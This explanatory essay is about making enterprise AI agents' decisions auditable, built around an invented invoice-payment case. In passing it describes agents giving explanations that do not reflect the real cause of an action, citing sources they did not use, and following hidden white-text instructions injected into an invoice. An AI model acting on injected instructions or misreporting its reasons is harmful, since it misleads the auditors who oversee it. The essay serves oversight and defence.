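# Making the decisions of enterprise AI agents auditable

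## What it means to audit an agent's decision

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other systems by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. Companies now let agents pay invoices, change customer records and send messages. Auditing an agent's decision means establishing afterwards, from records an outsider can check, what the agent did, whether the rules allowed it and who or what was responsible. The word comes from accounting, where an auditor tests a company's books against invoices, receipts and bank statements rather than taking the bookkeeper's word for them.

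There is no generally accepted definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes features that agents commonly share. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Software agents are not new, and some older ones follow fixed rules. The difficulties with auditing come mostly from newer agents built around a language model.

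### From a request to a payment

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot make a payment on its own. The code around the model, called the harness, turns it into an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) define the harness more precisely as all the code that runs between one call to the model and the next.

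Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay the supplier invoices due that day. The harness first assembles a prompt from the request, the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and anything loaded from memory or company documents. The model returns text that may include a tool call, which is a structured request to run an operation with stated arguments, such as "look up purchase order" with an order number. The harness parses the call, runs the operation on the company's purchasing system and puts the result into the next prompt. This loop repeats, perhaps a dozen times, until the model produces a call to the payment tool with a payee, an account number and an amount. The harness passes the call on, and the payment system moves the money.

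So the model contributes only a few lines of text to the payment. Whether those lines have any effect depends on the harness and on the permissions the company has given the agent. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is the degree to which it can choose its own steps. An agent that must follow a detailed payment procedure may have little autonomy and still be able to move a great deal of money.

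The harness also matters to an auditor because all of the model's input and output passes through it, and it usually writes the record of the run. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, describe it as the place where audit evidence is "produced or lost". They also cite measurements from coding agents in which one harness processed up to 40 times as much text per solved task as another around the same model, and in which the ranking of models reversed between harnesses. These figures concern cost and accuracy and don't directly measure anything about payments, but they suggest that an auditor who knows only which model a company used knows rather little about the agent.

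### Why a payment differs from a wrong answer

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats an ordinary chat answer as the limiting case of an agent, with one call to the model and no external action. A wrong chat answer does harm only if a reader believes it and acts on it, and the reader has a chance to check it first. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, similarly distinguishes generative AI, which makes content for people to use or act on, from agents, which can act without waiting for a person. An agent could send money to the wrong account before anyone has a chance to check.

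Most of what an agent does is harmless, such as looking up a purchase order. An action is high-risk if it is hard to reverse, costly, regulated or harmful to someone if wrong. The label applies to the action rather than the agent because the same agent may perform both kinds within a minute. IMDA's factors for judging the severity of a mistake include whether the agent can write to a system or only read from it, how much error the business area tolerates, and how easily someone can undo the result. For example, an agent can move a meeting it has put on the wrong day but cannot take back an email to an outside party. IMDA also gives a payment above a preset amount as an example of a step at which an otherwise independent agent should need human approval.

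Dayos, an automation firm whose account appears in IMDA's framework, used such a classification when it replaced its internal IT help desk with an agent. It scored each type of request on three criteria: how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer samples its work every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before anything runs. The remaining 10%, including security changes and production deployments, form the top tier. These are the company's own figures. IT tickets are an easier case than payments, but the same three criteria apply to both.

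IMDA distinguishes two ways a high-risk action can go wrong. An erroneous action gets something wrong, such as the date of an appointment. An unauthorised action falls outside what the agent may do, such as acting on a matter that company policy required it to refer to a person. An action can have either fault without the other. For example, a payment can be unauthorised even if it reaches the right supplier in the right amount.

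There is a case for not letting agents take such actions at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, read plainly, excludes large supplier payments. Yet their guidance also includes scenarios in which agents handle procurement and approve payments, so they evidently expect companies to use agents this way.

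### Why ordinary software needs less of this

Companies have automated payments for decades without worrying much about why the program made a particular decision. A conventional payment program contains explicit rules, such as one that stops a payment if it exceeds a limit and has no purchase order. An auditor who wants to know why a payment went through can run that day's version of the program on the same inputs and follow the branches it takes. That path can be read as the reason for the result, because nothing else produced it. Real systems are messier, with undocumented settings and staff overrides, but the principle holds well enough for auditors to rely on it.

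An auditor cannot trace a language model's decision to a line of code that applies a rule. The company may have written "never pay without a purchase order" into the agent's instructions, but that text only influences the model's output and does not determine it. Running the agent again does not explain the original decision either. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that prompts that look identical can lead to different actions, because the model's output has a random element and because the surrounding context and the state of other systems vary. If the agent paid without a purchase order and a second run stops because the order is missing, the second run does not show why the first one went ahead. The auditor also cannot rely on asking the agent, because the reason it gives for an action may differ from what caused it.

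One response is to move as much as possible back into ordinary code. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes an enterprise prototype rebuilt this way. The developers moved fixed behaviour out of a growing prompt and into versioned contract files that a person can inspect and a program can check, and left the model to compose the wording that readers see. When they deliberately broke some of the contracts, the harness flagged the breaches. When they removed parts of the enforcement, they found that instructions in the prompt could not replace the check in code. The trial used fixed scenarios and a limited slice of public data, so it provides little evidence about how an agent would behave in a working finance department. The approach also reduces the problem without removing it, because as long as the model chooses which tool to call and with what arguments, part of the decision has no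 code path to read.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for any violation. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and makes available enough trustworthy evidence for accountability to be possible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

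Nian and colleagues give the example of an enterprise agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. An audit must then establish what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Its success depends on what the company chose to record long before the incident. If the records lack a fact needed to apply the policy, the correct verdict is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, which range from whether the actions can be recovered to whether the evidence has stayed intact.

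They also claim that, for most deployed agent systems, the three questions cannot be answered with confidence. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. It includes a scan of six open-source projects for security flaws, made with their own tool, and they acknowledge that they examined no commercial deployments and did not fully audit any system. Some support comes from a study, reported by Shah and Kathrotia, that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so nobody could use them to check a rule that an approval must come before a payment.

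The traces used to audit an agent also have other uses. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents' steps and sources can be recorded, lists debugging, verification, safety enforcement and recovery among them. The practical reason to distinguish these uses is that a log good enough for one may be useless for another.

Monitoring is meant to notice or stop trouble while the agent runs. A monitoring screen may show that a payment tool ran at 10:42 and returned no error. James Alan Miller, an editor at the trade publisher TechTarget, points out that a dashboard can show that an agent completed a step but cannot prove that it should have. An audit is still needed even when the system blocks bad actions. Nian and colleagues argue that an action the system allowed still needs a trace, and that if a person overrode a block, someone will want to know who did it and why.

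Debugging looks for a fault in order to repair it. An engineer is satisfied if the agent works next time and doesn't need evidence that would persuade a hostile outsider. Debugging also doesn't require a rule to judge the agent against. An agent can break company policy while doing exactly what its developers intended, so a violation isn't always a bug. Debugging is still difficult. On a benchmark of logs from failed multi-agent runs, cited by Shah and Kathrotia, the best of three initial methods found the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases.

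Finally, an explanation is an account of why something happened, given to someone who wants to understand it. The agent may provide one. An auditor can use an explanation as a lead or as a claim to test, but even a clear and true explanation may not establish whether the action was allowed.

### The payment of invoice INV-2291

In an invented case, a company's accounts-payable agent pays a supplier's invoice, INV-2291, for €48,200 on 12 May. The supplier's bank details had been changed by email on 9 May.

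The company has a rule for large payments, PAY-4, now in version 3. For any payment above €25,000 it requires:

- a matching purchase order, which shows that the company ordered these goods on these terms;
- a goods receipt, which shows that they arrived;
- if the bank details changed within 30 days, a telephone call-back to the supplier, recorded by an employee.

The call-back guards against a familiar fraud in which someone breaks into a supplier's mailbox, or imitates its email address, and writes to say that the supplier has a new bank account. The order, delivery and debt are all real, so the purchase order and goods receipt look correct even though the account number is false. Nothing in the case shows that this happened with INV-2291, and the email may well have been genuine.

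The agent's stated reason for paying is that "the invoice matches the purchase order and the goods were received". Both statements are true, but no call-back is on record.

Miller distinguishes an ordinary log of events, which shows what happened, when and with whose approval, from a record of the decision, which also shows what evidence was available, which rule applied, what a human reviewer actually saw and who owned the outcome. An auditor of this payment would need both, and would probably begin with questions like these:

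- Which account received the €48,200, and does any system outside the agent's harness confirm it?
- Who entered the new bank details on 9 May, and what did that person or program check first?
- Which purchase order and which goods receipt did the agent retrieve, and in what version?
- Did the prompt on 12 May contain PAY-4 at all, and if so, was it version 3? Did it contain the date on which the bank details changed?
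- Did nobody telephone the supplier, or did an employee call and fail to record it? Can the existing records tell these apart?
- Did a person approve the payment? If so, what was on the screen at that moment, and did that person have the authority to waive the call-back?
- Did the match with the purchase order and the arrival of the goods lead to the payment, or did the agent merely mention them?
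- Could anyone, or the agent itself, have altered the records since 12 May?
- If the payment broke the rule, who answers for it: the employee who started the run, the team that set up the agent, or whoever accepted the email?

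## An action, its cause and its justification

The agent's sentence about the matching order and the delivered goods is true, but it doesn't show whether PAY-4 allowed the payment of INV-2291 or what led the model to produce the payment call, and each of those questions needs its own evidence.

### What each term covers

The action is what happened in the world. On 12 May, €48,200 left the company's account for the bank account named in the email of 9 May, which bank records can establish without the agent's help. Whether a reason supports an action depends on how the action is described. In his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined flipping a switch, which turns on a light and also alerts a prowler nobody knew about. He counted this as one action under several descriptions, and the wish for light is a reason for it under only some of them. The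 agent's sentence supports the payment well if an auditor describes it as paying a supplier for delivered goods. But if the auditor describes it as sending €48,200 to an account that the company had held on file for three days, the purchase order and the goods receipt give no support, because neither is evidence of who owns the account.

The cause of an action is whatever in the inputs and the model's computation produced it. One practical test is to ask what would have happened if something had been different. If the agent would have held the payment had the goods receipt been missing from its prompt, the receipt was one of the causes. There are always other causes, such as the employee's request, without which there would have been no run. An auditor therefore has to specify which contrast to explain, for example why the agent paid the invoice rather than referring it to a person.

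The stated reason is the text in which the agent says why it acts or acted. It usually contains two claims. The first is about the documents, and anyone can check it by opening them. The second, often only implied, is that these facts led to the payment, which can't be checked that way.

The justification is the set of facts and rules that make the action permitted or right, whoever states them. For INV-2291, these are version 3 of PAY-4 and the documents it requires. A payment that meets PAY-4 is permitted even if the agent writes no explanation, and a well-written explanation cannot make up for a missing call-back.

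### Reasons in philosophy

Philosophers draw similar distinctions for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on. In its example, a corrupt finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, but her motivating reason is that it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

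Explanatory reasons are a third kind, and the encyclopedia uses Shakespeare's Othello to show why they need a separate name. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so her supposed infidelity cannot favour killing her. It still motivates him, but the fact that he believes she was unfaithful is what explains the killing.

A normative reason corresponds to what an auditor calls a justification, and an explanatory reason roughly to a cause. Motivating reasons are harder to apply to an agent. On most accounts in the encyclopedia, a consideration is a person's motivating reason only if the person believes or knows it, and many accounts also require that the person take it to favour the action. It is an open question whether a language model does anything of the kind, but an auditor need not answer it. The agent's stated reason is worded like a motivating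 reason, but the auditor can treat it as text whose relation to the cause needs testing.

Davidson's essay explains why that relation needs testing. A person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who vacuums early in the morning may have no time later and may also know that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The person sees both as reasons, but perhaps only one of them led to the vacuuming. Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the act. Some philosophers of the time thought instead that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar setting, as when we learn that a driver who raised an arm was signalling a turn. Davidson replied that the driver could have had a reason to signal but raised the arm for some other reason. Most philosophers now reject his further view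 that motivating reasons are mental states, but the distinction between having a reason and acting for it holds on either view. Likewise, even if the goods receipt was in the agent's prompt and the agent paid, the receipt may have made no difference to the decision.

Philosophers also disagree about which facts determine what someone ought to do. The encyclopedia discusses Judith Thomson's case of a person who comes home and flips a light switch, which burns a neighbour by a freak coincidence. Given all the facts, the person should have left the switch alone, but given what the person knew, flipping it was not wrong. Compliance with company rules mostly depends on what the company could know. If a fraudster had also taken over the supplier's telephone line, an employee could have recorded a call-back in good faith, and the payment would have met PAY-4 even though the company lost the money.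 If the new account really belongs to the supplier, the payment of INV-2291 turned out well but still lacked a required check.

### The same payment with one thing changed

In each variant below, the agent sends €48,200 to the same account on the same day. Everything else can change.

| Variant | What produced the payment | What the agent wrote | Under PAY-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INV-2291 as it happened | Not established | The order matches and the goods arrived (true) | Not permitted, on the existing records |
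| Complete documents that the agent never opened | The supplier's place on a list of "preferred partners" | "Preferred partners need no checks" | Permitted |
| A reason given the next day | Not established | Nothing on 12 May; on 13 May, a correct list of the order, receipt and call-back | Permitted |
| An invoice marked "urgent" | The word "urgent" | The order matches and the goods arrived (true) | Permitted |

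In the original case, the agent gives a true and relevant reason for a payment that PAY-4 forbids. Suppose instead that an employee had telephoned the supplier and recorded the call in a system that the agent never reads. PAY-4 would then permit the payment. The model's input and output would still be identical, so the cause and the stated reason would be the same. An auditor who understood the model's computation perfectly therefore could not tell from it alone whether the payment was allowed.

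Like the corrupt minister, the agent that trusts preferred partners makes a permitted payment for a bad reason. The records can help identify the cause of the payment, but only by ruling causes out. If a complete log shows that the contents of the goods receipt never entered the prompt, the receipt cannot have led the model to pay. It is much harder to show that something in the prompt was the cause.

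In the variant with the late reason, an employee asks on 13 May why the agent made the payment on 12 May. The agent looks up three documents and lists them correctly. The list is a useful guide to the justification, and an auditor can check every item on it, but text written on 13 May cannot have caused a payment the day before. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends making an agent commit to a reason before it acts, since a reason written later may be a rationalisation. It also recommends labelling any such text as the model's own report. Committing to a reason first solves only the timing problem, because an agent can still write a reason that has little to do with what it then does. Experiments on models' reasoning text test how often this happens.

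The company could test whether the word "urgent" caused the payment by replaying the run many times on a copy of its systems. Suppose the agent nearly always paid when the word was there and nearly always referred the invoice to a person when it was not. The word would then be the cause, even though the documents were complete and the agent cited them correctly. The bank entry, the stated reason and the verdict under PAY-4 would all have been the same if the documents had been the cause. The encyclopedia describes a similar human case, in which a person leaves for an appointment at five because a clock shows five, when the clock has stopped and happens to show the right time.

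### People who name the wrong cause

People can be wrong about what caused their own actions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop to judge which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, so position influenced their choice. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewers asked directly.

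In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as the reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When an experimenter suggested that the words had an effect, about a third agreed, but for some cues far more students agreed than the cue had plausibly influenced.

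People also credited causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a harrowing passage from a John Updike novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, yet 86% of those who read it said that it increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted almost the same effect. To explain such results, Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who are asked what caused their response often judge what would plausibly cause it, without observing their own thinking at all. On this account, they are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Their answers would therefore be wrong in the cases that most interest an auditor, where the cause was implausible.

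In a 2005 experiment published in *Science*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested the reports more directly. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the participants then received the photograph they had chosen and explained the choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed at the time in only about 13% of these trials. Otherwise they generally explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been reasons for the original choice. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues observed that no empirical research programme was continuing the work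 of Nisbett and Wilson's article, although it was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness research.

There is evidence that people sometimes know why they act. Nisbett and Wilson chose many of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about them, although their own guesses about which factors would matter were no better than the participants' reports. People also do not always prefer the item on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* cites several experiments in which they favoured the middle one. More importantly, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes or films, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to estimate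 the actual process from the choices. People described their own process more accurately than informed observers did. If their reports were only plausible guesses, the observers should have done as well. Morris and colleagues conclude that people often know how they made such choices.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper, objects that the stocking study asked people about the wrong thing. It argues that the position of the stockings is a cause of the decision process but not part of it, so failing to report the position does not show that people are unaware of how they decide. This may well be a sound defense of introspection, but it is less helpful to an auditor, who wants to know what caused the agent to pay INV-2291.

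None of these studies involved a language model, and a model could be better or worse than a person at reporting the causes of its actions. But the studies are evidence against assuming that a reason caused an action just because the reason is sensible and confidently stated.

### Whether a plausible rationale is an explanation

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes the corresponding argument about language models. The paper concerns models that researchers use to account for human decisions, such as why a person refused a gamble. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

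1. Predicting a decision, giving a sensible rationale for it and explaining it are different achievements. An explanation has to track whatever generated, constrained or shaped the decision.
2. A system can predict and rationalise without explaining. It could predict choices from correlations and then write persuasive text about whatever it had predicted.
3. Researchers usually offer accurate predictions, plausible rationales or reasoning text that improves predictions. A system that merely predicts and rationalises could supply all of these.
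4. Researchers should credit a model only with the strongest achievement that their evidence supports.
5. So they should not yet credit language models with explaining decisions.

Wang's argument depends mainly on the claim about existing evidence, which Wang supports with the example of gambles. A person who turns one down may dislike losses in particular or risk in general, or may have noticed only the most striking outcome. A correct prediction of the refusal is consistent with all three explanations. Readers who find the model's rationale convincing have judged the text, not its source. Reasoning text that helps a model predict is better evidence, because it has some connection with the person's behaviour. Still, a model could learn to write whatever leads to the right prediction, in familiar psychological terms, without capturing how the person decided.

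Wang doesn't apply the argument to an agent explaining its own actions, but much of it carries over. When a model explains a person's choice, its text may not reflect its own computation, and that computation may not reflect the person's thinking. When an agent explains its own payment, only the first mismatch can occur, but it is still a problem. A different model given the invoice, the purchase order, the goods receipt and the fact that someone paid would probably write much the same sentence as the agent did. It would be in a similar position to the students who guessed the effect of a passage they had never read. If a bystander could have written the sentence, its plausibility is poor evidence that the agent had special access to the cause.

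Wang sets four requirements for an account to deserve more credit. It should specify what it claims to track, the evidence should distinguish it from mere rationalisation, the test should suit the claim, and the conclusion should not go beyond what was tested. For INV-2291, the claim might be that the goods receipt made the difference between paying and holding. A suitable test would replay the decision many times without the receipt and check whether the agent still paid. A positive result would apply only to that model, prompt and kind of invoice. Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can't return a person to the moment before a choice and change one of the conditions.

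One reply is that people rationalise too, so holding models to a higher standard is unfair. Wang answers that psychologists do not take people's reports at face value either, and use them as data that need checking. Another reply is that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts this for communication, and it seems right for audits too, because an agent's rationale that leads an auditor to the correct purchase order is useful whatever produced it.

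The word "yet" is a weaker point in the argument. Wang offers no new experiment and deliberately sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough, arguing that different kinds of decision need different tests. Someone could therefore accept all four requirements and still hold that a particular, well-tested account already meets them. The argument does establish that whoever claims the account is an explanation has to produce the evidence.

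### Whether an auditor can ignore the cause

Because causes are so hard to establish, an auditor might decide to do without them. On this view, the company wants to know whether its payments are allowed, which depends on the rules and documents, and the model's computation matters only to engineers.

For one payment and one rule like PAY-4, the auditor doesn't need the agent's stated reason, because PAY-4 requires certain documents and doesn't mention motives. The auditor should probably reach a verdict on INV-2291 before reading the reason, since a persuasive explanation can distract from a missing call-back. Similarly, in a conventional payment audit, an auditor with a valid order, receipt and call-back record doesn't need to ask what the clerk was thinking.

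This view fails, however, when a rule concerns the cause itself. Suppose company policy allows the agent to pay a small supplier at any time within 30 days. The agent pays some suppliers after five days and others after 29, depending on whether the owner's name sounds foreign. Every payment is on time and has its documents, so an auditor who checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong. But a rule against discrimination forbids certain grounds for a decision, so the auditor needs evidence of those grounds to apply it. Comparing otherwise similar suppliers, or rerunning the same invoice under different names, could provide some. In some cases, such as when credit is refused, the law also requires the company to give the affected person the actual reasons.

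Someone might also manipulate the agent by hiding white text in an invoice that tells it to pay immediately. If the goods have arrived and an employee has recorded the call-back, the payment meets PAY-4, and a check of the documents finds nothing wrong. But the agent has followed an instruction from outside the company, and whoever wrote it may now know that the method works and try it with a false invoice. The company needs to discover the cause while the payments are still legitimate.

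The cause also affects who should answer for a breach. A verdict of "not permitted" on INV-2291 does not assign responsibility. If the agent paid because its developers had left PAY-4 out of the prompt, they are largely at fault. If PAY-4 was in the prompt and an employee's message told the agent to skip the call-back, the employee bears much of the responsibility, though perhaps the developers should have kept such an instruction from working.

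Finally, past payments being permitted is a poor basis for predicting whether the next one will be. Suppose clerks prepare invoices carefully, and 98 of every 100 marked "urgent" have complete documents. An agent that pays anything marked "urgent" will then make permitted payments 98% of the time, which may be about as good as an agent that reads the documents but occasionally misses something. If the clerks become careless and only 70 in 100 are complete, the first agent drops to 70%, while the second may get only slightly worse. An auditor could not have distinguished the two agents by their old verdicts under PAY-4, but might have done so by giving each an incomplete invoice marked "urgent".

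## Linking a decision to its evidence

The agent's reason for paying INV-2291 mentions an invoice, a purchase order and a delivery, but not which versions of the documents it read or which lines it relied on. An evidence link records those details by connecting one factual claim to the exact source, version and passage that support it. With these links, an auditor can check each claim without repeating the agent's search.

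### Building the links

Linking a decision to its evidence starts with splitting the agent's stated reason into separate claims. "The invoice matches the purchase order and the goods were received" contains at least two, and "matches" covers several more, because the supplier, items, quantities and prices all have to agree. Each claim must also make sense on its own. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer with a citation on the single word "tallest", where the full claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. "The goods were received" has to become "the company received the goods on this purchase order", because otherwise a receipt for another delivery would seem to support it.

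Each claim then needs the source's identifier and version, the passage, and the time the agent retrieved it. The harness should fill these in because it handled the retrieval, whereas a model can write an identifier that doesn't exist. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes software that keeps a table of each session's evidence and rejects any citation missing from it, which reduced invented references. The harness should also keep a copy of the passage in case the source changes. When Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested research agents' citations in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, they read the documents from the agents' logs instead of fetching the web pages again, so later changes to the pages could not affect the result.

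Next comes a test of whether the passage supports the claim. A program can compare amounts, dates and account numbers. For claims in prose, a person or a second language model has to judge whether the passage is enough to establish the claim. Hirsch and colleagues automated this as follows:

1. A model copies out, word for word, every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together do not fully support it, the sentence counts as a hallucination.
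2. The procedure drops the passages that had no citation of their own and repeats the test. If the sentence now fails, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. It keeps only the passages whose citations also appear on the sentence and tests once more. A failure here means that the sentence's own citations are missing or incomplete.

The procedure distinguishes an invented claim from a sound one with a bad reference. It gave the same label as human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. That is good enough to find weak spots across thousands of sentences, but probably not to settle a dispute over one large payment.

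Claims that fail the test should stay in the record, marked as unsupported. If the harness deletes them, the auditor won't know that the agent made claims without a source.

### Cited, supporting and used sources

An agent cites a source if its text refers to it. The source supports a claim if its contents establish the claim, and the agent used the source if it made a difference to the decision. People often treat a citation as proof that the source supports the claim and that the agent used it.

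An auditor can check citation and support by reading the agent's sentence and opening the goods receipt. It is harder to establish whether the agent used the receipt. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model may recall an answer from its training and then attach a document that happens to agree. The text could be the same as if the model had relied on the document. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

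Asking the model what it relied on does not help much. In one test in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), an ordinary model credited a passage in 98% of the cases where the passage had influenced its answer, but also in 65% of the cases where it had not. At those rates, if an auditor initially saw a 50% chance that the goods receipt mattered, hearing the agent say it did would raise that only to about 60%. Special training cut the rate of false credits to between 21% and 38%, but the model then missed some true ones.

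A better test is to remove the source and run the agent again. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, did this for a system that answers questions from ten retrieved documents. Ideally, they would have measured how far removing a document shifts the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. Their software did not expose those probabilities, so they compared the two texts instead:

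influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the citations)

Both changes range from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. In the worked example, the model correctly answered that the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited exactly the right two documents. Yet the test classed one of the cited documents as having little influence and seven uncited ones as influential.

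The example is weaker than it looks. The average influence score was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so none of the ten documents can have scored much below 0.7, and the labels depended on small differences around the median. The small 3-billion-parameter model apparently reworded its answer whichever document was missing. Faizan and Alharthi also left the removal test out of their full run of 7,405 questions, because the test needs about 11 model runs per question. The example still shows that a perfect set of citations is little evidence of which documents affected the output.

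The comparison is easier for a payment, because the agent either sends €48,200 to the same account or does not. Repeating the runs often enough can rule out chance, but two difficulties would remain. The invoice and the purchase order both state the price, so removing either one might change nothing even though the agent used both. An agent that stops when the goods receipt is missing may also be reacting to the receipt's absence rather than its contents. Replacing the receipt with one that shows a short delivery would be a clearer test.

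### The claims behind INV-2291

The table below adds invented reference numbers and times to the case. The harness recorded the links for the agent's two claims on 12 May. An auditor added the other rows on 20 May.

| Claim | Made by | Source, version and passage | Retrieved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice matches the purchase order | Agent | INV-2291 and PO-8814, revision 1: supplier, items, quantities, prices | 12 May, 10:39 | Supported |
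| The company received the goods on PO-8814 | Agent | Goods receipt GR-5520: quantities and delivery date | 12 May, 10:40 | Supported |
| The supplier's bank details changed within 30 days before the payment | Auditor | Supplier record, change history: entry of 9 May | 20 May | Supported |
| An employee recorded a call-back to the supplier | Auditor, from PAY-4 | Call-back register: search for this supplier, 9 to 12 May | 20 May | No entry found |
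| The new account belongs to the supplier | Nobody, though the payment assumes it | Email of 9 May: account number | 20 May | Not established |

Each claim in the agent's part of the table links to a passage that supports it. But the fact that decides the case under PAY-4 is in the fourth row, which the agent did not write. Checking the agent's links would not have revealed that fact, because the check covers only the claims the agent made.

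Software can help look for omissions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests whether a summary includes a fact by changing that fact in the source and measuring how much less likely the summary becomes. The likelihood should fall more if the summary expresses the fact than if it leaves it out. But a user has to supply the fact, because the method doesn't choose which facts to check. For a payment, the obvious source for that list is the rule, so an auditor should write down what PAY-4 requires before looking at what the agent cited.

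### Evidence that is old, disputed or missing

A link can be accurate and still mislead because the evidence is out of date. tianpan.co recommends recording how old each piece of data was when the agent decided, and gives the example of an agent that sets prices during a flash sale using stock figures from 45 minutes earlier. Some claims go out of date faster than others: the date the goods arrived will not change, but "the supplier has not disputed this order" could become false within minutes. If the agent read the supplier's record at eight and paid at eleven, the link should give both times, and the payment tool should probably read the account number again just before paying.

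Contradicting evidence is lost if the record can hold only supporting passages. Suppose the agent had also retrieved a March invoice showing the supplier's old account number, but cited only the email of 9 May. Its links would not show the conflict. The harness can prevent this by checking each claim against everything the agent retrieved and recording the passages that conflict with it. It shouldn't automatically favor the newer source, because in this kind of fraud the false account number is always the newer one.

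The link for the missing call-back can't point to a passage, because the evidence is a search that found nothing. It must instead record which register the agent searched, for which supplier and dates, when, and with what result. It must also distinguish an empty result from a search that failed or that the agent had no permission to run. Even a sound search shows only that the register has no entry, which is enough to decide the matter under PAY-4 but does not establish whether anyone telephoned.

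A source that supports one claim well may offer little support for a similar claim. The email of 9 May is good evidence that somebody asked the company to use a new account, but poor evidence that the supplier owns that account. A second email from the same mailbox would add almost no evidence of ownership, because whoever controlled the mailbox could have written both. A link should therefore show who could have written the passage it cites. The auditor also needs this information to judge whether the record itself can be trusted.

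Finally, an agent may cite its own earlier notes. If its memory contains the line "bank details for this supplier verified", a later run can cite that line and appear to have evidence. Hirsch and colleagues measured how errors enter such notes in research systems where one agent searches, another writes notes and a third, the orchestrator, writes the report. In one system, AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts copied from single documents had a fault, compared with 70.8% of the sampled sentences in the notes. When AI-Q's orchestrator received the extracts instead of the notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, but the standard errors were about 4 points each, so the gain is uncertain. Another system sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a source. In practice, a company can let a chain of links pass through a note, but the chain has to end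 at something the agent did not write.

### How often citations fail

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations of four early AI search engines. On average, 74.5% of the citations supported the statement they accompanied, ranging from 63.6% to 89.5% across the engines. Many statements also lacked full support. Bing Chat's citations, for example, fully supported only 58.7% of its statements.

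Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents, adds citations after it has already arrived at an answer. They took a short phrase that the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added only that phrase to the end of a different document and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had earlier cited it for something else. This suggests that the model often chose citations by matching words. Because the researchers had altered the documents to induce such citations, the 57% figure doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, though the paper's abstract comes close to presenting it that way.

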